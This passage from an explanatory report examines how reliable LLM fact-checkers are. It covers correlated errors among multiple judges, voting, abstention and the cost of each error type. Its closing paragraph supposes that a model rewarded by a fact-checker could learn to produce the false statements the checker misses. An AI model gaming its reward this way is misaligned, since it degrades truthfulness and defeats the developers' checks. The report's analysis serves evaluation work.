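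A verdict's reliability also depends on the mix of false claims. In the invented example near the start of this report, Checker A wrongly labels 20% of refuted claims and 45% of NEI claims as supported, so its q0 would fall if more of the false claims were NEI.

Lee and colleagues suggest dividing answers into groups, such as short and long, then measuring the rates and correcting the total for each group before combining the results. For a fact checker, claims could be grouped by number of hops and by whether they involve a calculation or a table. Each group would need its own hand-labelled claims, which takes a lot of work.

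### Second opinions

A second checker helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that both have the rates in the main example and that a fifth of the claims are true. If the correlation between their errors is r, then the chance that both accept a claim that isn't true is

(1 − q0)² + r × q0(1 − q0)

With independent errors (r = 0), this is 2.25%, and a claim that both label supported is true 91% of the time, up from 61% with one checker. With r = 0.4, the figure is 76%. With r = 0.95, it is only 62%. (These figures assume the same correlation on true claims.)

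#### Two different kinds of checker

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also measured how often each of their three LLMs agreed with the older classifier paired with it. The table compares the claims on which the two agreed and those on which they didn't. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| LLM | Accuracy alone | Share of claims with agreement | Accuracy of shared verdicts | LLM's accuracy when they disagreed |
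|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 31% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 33% | 89% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 38% | 78% | 77% |

Agreement helped users judge verdicts from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 but was almost no help with Mistral's. It was also uncommon, so a newsroom that accepted only shared verdicts would still have to check more than 60% of the claims by hand.

#### Panels of similar judges

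*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to choosing among the three usual verdicts. The correct label for each of the 1,000 main test items was the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

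All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 (91%) and wrong on 29. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect doubtful labels.

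Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models' errors are more strongly correlated when both are accurate, and when they share a developer or base architecture.

In an example from Eldifrawi and colleagues, three models agreed on a verdict that seems to be wrong. AVeriTeC labels as true the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't protect the general public from coronavirus. Newer search results described early statements discouraging the public from buying masks and a later reversal of that advice, and Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B all called the claim false. Eldifrawi and colleagues attribute this to outdated evidence in the dataset, but the claim is about what the Surgeon General said before the reversal, so the reversal doesn't make it false.

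#### Asking the same model again

Repeating the question is easier to set up but gives even less independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled several judgments from the same model on LLMBar, a test of which of two responses is better. Errors in repeated judgments had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. These results are for preference judgments, and the correlations could differ for fact checking.

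A study of real claims found a somewhat larger benefit. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims, with the annotated evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 186. A vote of five readings, each with the passages in a different order, was right on 196, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). Voting used about five times as many tokens. Part of the gain may come from reordering the evidence, which can make the readings differ.

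The same study tested a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side it is meant to support. The Tribunal issues a verdict if the accepted quotations settle the claim, and otherwise abstains.

Replacing the 9B model's verdict whenever the Tribunal reached one gave 195 correct verdicts, about as many as the vote gave with similar resources. It also overturned seven correct verdicts. Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable or its errors more independent of the original model's.

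### Confidence and abstention

A user might accept only verdicts in which the model expresses high confidence. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each answer option in medical multiple-choice questions as true or false and state their confidence. On questions that GPT-5.5 answered from memory, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 8.5 points on average.

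This makes confidence useful for deciding which verdicts to check first, but not reliable enough to confirm any single verdict. The confidence scores that LLMs report can be even less useful in other tasks. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) describes "confidence saturation", in which these scores become uninformative.

#### Letting the model decline

Ranjan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". Here are the results on MedReason, one of their two datasets, when the models answered from memory and when they were given expert-based reasoning as evidence.

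| Model and evidence | Accuracy when forced to answer | Share answered with "unknown" allowed | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from memory | 88.9% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5, supplied reasoning | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 84.3% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, supplied reasoning | 93.7% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The option to answer "unknown" raised accuracy on answered items by less than a point. With the supplied reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for 3.2% of items, and its share of correct verdicts across all items fell by 2.7 points, from 95.6% to 92.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it would have been right on more than four-fifths of the items it declined. When it worked from memory, the same calculation gives about half, so a larger share of its "unknown" answers replaced wrong verdicts.

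A small test of fact checking with web search also shows little benefit from letting a system answer "uncertain". *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 95 claims. The system that could answer "uncertain" did so for six claims and got two of the other 89 wrong. A simpler search system answered all 95 and also got two wrong. These errors are too few to show which system is safer, but the six abstentions did create work for human reviewers.

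Models can also abstain too often. In the AVeriTeC experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 27B was right on only 156 claims, 30 fewer than the 9B version. The larger model answered NEI for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one, though it was slightly more accurate when it did decide (81% against 75%). *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, in an earlier test without supplied evidence, declined to classify 43% of claims in a multilingual collection and had an accuracy of only 73%.

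How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests LLMs that look for invented references in bibliographies. Rewording the prompt raised the share of references that Claude Sonnet labeled uncertain from 2.0% to 8.7%. Users therefore need to measure the abstention rate with the exact prompt they use.

LLM fact checkers don't always abstain when evidence is missing. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the models and Tribunals they tested still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because a model can remember a public claim or find something relevant in an unrelated passage, but the user would have had no proper evidence for them.

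### What each error costs

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) assume that false support is the most harmful error in science, followed by false refutation, and that abstention does no harm. Endorsing an ineffective treatment, for example, is usually worse than withholding judgment. By that measure alone, the best policy would be never to answer, so they also consider how many claims the system answers.

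The right ranking of the models depends on the use. The table applies the measured error rates of Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B on scientific claims to 1,000 claims in each of three uses. The share of true claims in each use is an assumption, and the error rates would probably differ in practice.

| Use and share of true claims | False claims accepted, Mistral | False claims accepted, Qwen3 | True claims not accepted, Mistral | True claims not accepted, Qwen3 |
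|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for human fact-checkers, 20% | 160 | 24 | 36 | 74 |
| Publishing verdicts, 50% | 100 | 15 | 90 | 185 |
| Filtering a model's output, 90% | 20 | 3 | 162 | 333 |

#### Screening claims for people

Suppose human fact-checkers review every claim that the LLM doesn't label as supported. If the LLM labels a false claim as supported, nobody reviews it, whereas if it rejects a true claim, someone has to spend time reviewing it.

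Qwen3 would send 850 claims to human reviewers, and Mistral would send 676. Of the 174 extra claims, 136 would be false ones that Mistral had let through. Qwen3, the stricter model, therefore seems better at catching false claims, but it would reduce the number to review by only 15%, and reviewers' time is scarce. Saju and colleagues cite an estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year from more than 400 organisations, or about 275 each. If a team can't review everything the checker passes on, it also needs a way to rank the claims.

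#### Publishing verdicts automatically

Here both errors reach the public. False support endorses a false claim, and false rejection can damage the reputation of someone who told the truth. Before publishing a verdict, a publisher can compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of a human check. If a wrong verdict costs 20 times as much as a check, the publisher should publish automatically only when the chance of error is below 5%. "Supported" verdicts from the checker with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.85 meet that limit only if more than three-quarters of the incoming claims are true.

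Keeping "refuted" separate from "not enough evidence" (NEI) also helps. When Qwen3 failed to support a true scientific claim, it answered NEI about nine times in ten. A publisher that showed every unsupported claim as false would therefore label true claims false when the model had usually found only that the evidence was insufficient.

Explanations don't necessarily help readers judge a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw none, and retrieved passages were a safer aid. In another study they cite, fact-checks written by a language model didn't help readers tell true headlines from false ones, and an "unsure" answer affected readers' judgments.

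A label alone does not give professional fact-checkers what they ask for. According to research reviewed by Pavlíček and colleagues, they want explanations that others can verify and that state what is uncertain or missing. Eldifrawi and colleagues, drawing on interviews and other work summarised by Warren and colleagues in 2025, add that fact-checkers prefer original sources to news reports about them and want direct links to the evidence.

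#### Filtering and rewarding a model's output

When a checker deletes the sentences it judges unsupported from a chatbot's answer, false support leaves an error in the answer and false rejection removes a true sentence. Most sentences in this example are true, so the stricter Qwen3 would catch 17 more false sentences than Mistral but delete 171 more true ones. That might be acceptable for medical advice, but it would make many ordinary answers much less useful. Showing a warning beside a doubtful sentence would do less harm than deleting it.

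If developers instead use the checker's verdict as a reward in training, its errors can affect everything the model writes later. False support rewards the model for false statements, so the model could learn to produce the kinds the checker misses, such as small additions that the source doesn't mention. The checker's q0 would then fall on the new output even though the checker hadn't changed. False rejection could teach the model to leave out exact figures if the checker often rejects them. Developers would therefore need to keep measuring both rates on the model's output during training.
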